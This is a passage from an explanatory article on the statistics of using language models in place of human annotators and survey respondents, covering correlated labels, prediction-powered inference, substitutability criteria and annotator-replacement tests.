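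| Labels of identified raters, jointly across items and on a retest | It "can stand in for this rater" on items of this kind | It can do so for other raters, new kinds of item or later dates |

"Reflects its raters" is the vaguest of the three claims. A reward model trained on majority labels could agree with the majority on every comparison and still treat a 51–49 split like a unanimous one. Accurate label rates would support the claim, but only for the reward model. The chatbot tuned with that model writes replies, so it has no label rates unless someone asks it to judge items. If 60% of raters prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, a chatbot that always answers briefly suits the majority but doesn't reflect the split.

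### When label rates are enough

Suppose a company shows each of its chatbot's draft replies to three annotators, newly drawn at random every time, and passes the reply if at least two say yes. If a share $p$ of all annotators would say yes, the reply passes with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3,$$

or 21.6% for a reply that 30% approve of. The company needs only the label rate to calculate this, because each annotator contributes one label. Simulated individuals would add nothing except sampling noise.

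Suppose the company has one panel of three annotators judge ten replies, each of which splits the population 50/50. The table compares a population whose answers are independent with one in which half the annotators always say yes and half always say no.

| | Independent answers | Half always yes, half never |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of replies passed | 5 | 5 |
| Probability that the panel passes all ten | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
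| Probability that it passes three to seven | 89% | 0 |

In the divided population, the panel passes everything if at least two of its members always say yes, which happens half the time. Otherwise it passes nothing. A model with perfect label rates and independent answers would predict the average correctly but give almost no probability to the two outcomes that occur.

Populations are rarely so divided, but even a weak correlation matters. If half the annotators say yes to any reply with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3, two labels from the same person correlate at only 0.16. The probability that the panel passes all ten replies is then 1.4%, fourteen times what it would be if the answers were independent.

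### How certain an average is

Correlated labels also affect the uncertainty of an average, even if the average itself is right. If each annotator gives $m$ labels and two labels from the same annotator have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the overall average exceeds that for independent labels by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, it is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$.

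Suppose 100 annotators all label the same 50 comments, and each comment splits them evenly. If the 5,000 labels were independent, the overall rate would have a 95% confidence interval of ±1.4 percentage points. The correct interval is ±3.4 points, so the labels give only as much precision as about 850 independent ones. A researcher who estimated the uncertainty from simulated annotators that matched the label rates perfectly but answered each comment independently would report ±1.4 points, and such intervals would contain the true rate only 58% of the time.

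The same mistake would also lead to bad planning. Collecting 500 labels from each annotator instead of 50 would reduce the variance by only 14%, whereas doubling the number of annotators would halve it.

Assuming independent labels can instead overstate the variance of a comparison. If 25 of the comments come from one website and 25 from another, and all pairs of comments are equally correlated, each annotator's general strictness cancels out of the difference between the websites. The variance of that difference is then 10% lower than it would be with independent labels.

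### The dispute over averages and individuals

Researchers who simulate survey respondents disagree about whether a useful simulation has to match individuals. Some argue that it doesn't, because social scientists mostly want to know about populations. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging generated data like a representative survey, by whether it reproduces the statistical patterns of the population. Its benchmark covers associations between variables and the order of life events as well as answer rates, so a model has to reproduce joint patterns well to score well. The models tested tended to reduce human variety to a few simplified types when the prompts contained little information about people.

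Researchers can also correct a wrong average with some human data, which supports this side. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with heuristic validation, in which researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. They consider heuristic validation useful for exploration, such as finding flaws in a planned study, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

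The other side holds that a model standing in for respondents has to match them individually. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, argue that comparing distributions can't show whether a model predicts a respondent coherently across topics. They gave language models about 600 people's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had the models predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest trained on other respondents. The prompts included the population's answer rates, so the language model's 5.5-percentage-point lead over the most common answer is a fair measure of how much the individual answers helped it.

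Matching individuals can matter even to someone who only wants to compare groups. Suppose 40% of both older and younger annotators flag a comment, but a model predicts 45% for the older group and 35% for the younger. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is right, but the ten-point difference between them is false. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The false mediation effects in the Lithuanian employee survey are a related problem.

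Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, give two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. The model must not have been trained on the test scenarios or on others from the population to which the researcher wants to generalise. Replacing human answers with simulated ones must also not change the population averages that define the quantity of interest. Researchers can meet the first condition by using models with public training data or scenarios written after training ended. They can hardly verify the second without the human data they hoped to replace.

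### What a correction with human data can do

A common method of calibration is prediction-powered inference. It needs $n$ people with both a human answer $Y$ and a prediction $\hat Y$, and $N$ further people from the same population with only a prediction. The estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j\right),$$

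where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the predictions.

Suppose 200 annotators have judged a comment and 30% flagged it. A model predicts that 45% of them would flag it, and that 43% of another 5,000 people would. The model overestimates the rate, but it does so in both predictions, so the error mostly cancels. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 30 − (45 − 43) = 28%.

Whether the estimate is more precise than the human average depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predictions and answers across people. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance falls by a share of

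$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, about the level that the digital twins in the Megastudy reached, this is 3.8%, and the 5,000 predictions are worth eight additional annotators. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.18, which gives an estimate of 29.6%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would increase the variance by almost 80%.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Human data can remove the bias from an average even if the model matches no individual. But in this example, the model reduces the number of human labels needed only if it predicts which people differ from the average. Reductions have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and that the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions.

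Annotation may allow a larger reduction in the number of human labels needed, because researchers often want an average over many comments. Suppose half of a website's comments have a label rate of 10% and the other half 90%. A researcher draws comments at random and gets one label on each, always from a different annotator. A model that predicts each comment's rate perfectly has a correlation of 0.8 with these labels, since the rates account for 0.16 of the labels' total variance of 0.25. By using the model's predictions on enough additional unlabeled comments, the researcher could reduce the variance of the estimated overall rate by 64% without simulating individual annotators. If the researcher instead wants to know how many people object to one comment, the model makes the same prediction for everyone and doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

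### Statistical substitutability

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, turn this dependence on the quantity into a criterion, which they call statistical substitutability. Suppose a study would normally need $N_0$ people. Simulated answers can substitute for some of them if an estimate from $n_L$ people and $N$ predictions is valid and at least as precise:

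$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\theta_{n_L,N}\big)\le\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\theta_{N_0}\big).$$

A claim of this kind applies only to one quantity, one study design and one population. A developer could say that a model replaces 10% of the annotators when estimating a particular rate, but not that it replaces annotators in general.

Even with unlimited predictions, this requires $\rho^2>1-n_L/N_0$. To replace a tenth of the sample, the correlation has to exceed 0.316.

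Wang and colleagues tested the digital twins from Twin-2K-500 on 12 behavioural experiments, each comparing two conditions. They subtracted each condition's average before correlating the twins' answers with people's, so reproducing the difference between conditions did not raise the correlation. In a framing experiment, which varied the wording of a choice, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, and the correlation was 0.003. The twins reproduced the effect fairly well but gave no information about which people would answer above or below their condition's average.

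The median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to give more weight to the share of lives saved than to their number, but the twins' effect in that experiment had the wrong sign. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins couldn't make up for the loss of 10% of the human participants in any of the 12 experiments.

In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 people, the twins appeared to make up the shortfall in 17.8% of random samples from the proportion dominance experiment. But this design requires a correlation of 0.33, and the correlation in the full data was 0.260, so these successes must have come from samples that happened to overestimate it. A researcher with only one such sample couldn't tell that its correlation was too high.

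Human answers can make a model's estimates accurate even when the model contributes almost nothing. In a second test, on how Americans misjudge the opposing party's attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's average correlation with people's answers was 0.017, and its estimates were off by 75 points on average. A correction based on 500 people's answers brought the estimates within 7 points of the human results. Reporting only the corrected figure would make the model look useful, although the 500 people supplied nearly all the information.

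These results come from surveys and experiments, but the criterion also applies to the panel example. A company might want to estimate the probability that one panel passes all ten replies. Label rates don't determine that probability, so the company would need several labels from each person to correct a model's estimate.

### The alternative annotator test

Developers often want to know whether they can use a model instead of hiring another annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test for this. It requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

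Researchers leave out one annotator, say Ada. For each item, they compare how well her label and the model's label agree with those of the remaining annotators. They then calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ada, and the share on which she does at least as well as the model. The model counts as beating Ada if its share is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance was 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so a model can beat an annotator while being slightly worse. Researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

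On nine of ten annotation datasets, at least one of the six models passed Calderon and colleagues' test with some form of prompt. This is reasonable evidence that a developer can use the model's labels in place of another person's when the labels will be combined into one answer per item. It isn't evidence that the model labels like a person, because Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model on their test gives the majority label for every item or, for numerical ratings, the average.

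Suppose three annotators each disagree with the other two on a third of the items, and a model always gives the majority label. When one of them, Ada, disagrees, the model agrees with both of the others and she agrees with neither. On all other items, she and the model give the same label. The model therefore agrees with the other two at least as well as Ada does on every item, and the same holds when it is compared with either of the other annotators. It passes with a perfect score, even though it reproduces none of the annotators' disagreements with the majority.

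Calderon and colleagues leave out each annotator in turn and rank models by the average share of items on which the model does at least as well as that annotator. If every annotator has labelled every item, shuffling each item's labels among the annotators leaves this average unchanged, so it contains no information about how each annotator's labels go together across items. They also caution that a model could look good if it is compared with deliberately weak annotators, and they recommend developing other methods for subjective tasks.

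### The version without shared annotators

The original test requires the same group of annotators to label all the items, which many datasets don't provide. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.4, disagreement is 0.6, so alpha must fall by less than 0.06.

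This test doesn't use annotators' identities, so a pass can't support any claim about answer profiles or named raters. Omar and colleagues say that a pass only shows that the model preserves the signal that annotators share. A pass also doesn't show what happens if the model supplies more than one of the three labels. For example, three copies of a model that always gives its most likely answer would agree on every item.

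With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47.3%, but several attempts on the same data give a model more chances to pass by luck. The test seems to identify accurate labels where correct answers exist. On a set of small photographs, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

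In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a human label with the model's increased agreement. This is useful to a developer who wants one reliable label per item, but for anyone who wants a realistic panel, it is a sign that the model gives typical answers too often. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, which a model also fails if it increases agreement too much. Even this version can't detect a wrong joint pattern, because it too ignores which annotator gave each label.

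Another version runs the test separately within each demographic group. On the 350 DICES conversations that all raters judged, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure means that the data didn't rule out an unacceptable loss of agreement, and with 13 groups, some failures could be due to chance.

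The test is least informative when people hardly agree. Because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold. So for much of the data that developers use to train chatbots, even the modest claim that a model can replace one annotator requires other evidence.

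### New items, new people, later dates and other prompts

A model that passes on one set of items may fail on another. In the Taiwanese election survey, the three language models were right 67% of the time on average about which party a person considered best at improving welfare, but only 23% of the time about the person's position on independence or unification with China. The second question was harder because it had eleven answer options, but the random forest still got it right 56% of the time. Each of the 14 questions had related questions among the 28 in the prompt, so even this test did not cover entirely new subjects.

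Developers can better support a claim about new items by listing all the comments a model will label and then having people label a random sample of them. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar procedure that Manning and Horton used for economic games. The error on the sample is a valid estimate of the error on the whole list, even if the model memorised some of the comments during training. The estimate doesn't extend to comments written after the list was made.

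Corrections may not carry over to new people either. In their test on party attitudes, Wang and colleagues estimated each model's error on one group of Americans and used it to correct predictions for the Twin-2K-500 participants. With Llama 4 Scout and a prompt that stated only a person's party, the correction increased the average difference between the predictions and the first group's results from 32.9 to 36.6 points. Most other corrections reduced the difference, but the Twin-2K-500 participants had never answered these questions, so nobody knows how accurate the corrected predictions are for them.

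Both the model and the raters' opinions can change over time. When Qwen3.8-27B replaced Qwen3.5-27B in the same test, the average error of its estimates for the first group fell from 18.0 to 15.8 points, while the average correlation with individual answers fell from 0.195 to 0.187. The drop in correlation is small, but it shows that a newer model can improve at one level of matching without improving at another. Repeating the test with the raters' old labels wouldn't reveal a change in their opinions.

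Changing the prompt can also reverse a result. When Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ratings of machine-written summaries, none passed with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four examples. More information about a person doesn't always help. Qwen3.8-27B's uncorrected estimates of party attitudes were off by 20.5 points when the prompt listed nine attributes of each person and by 29.2 points when it contained a longer written summary, whereas GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the summary. A developer who changes the prompt needs to repeat the test with human labels that weren't used to choose the new prompt.
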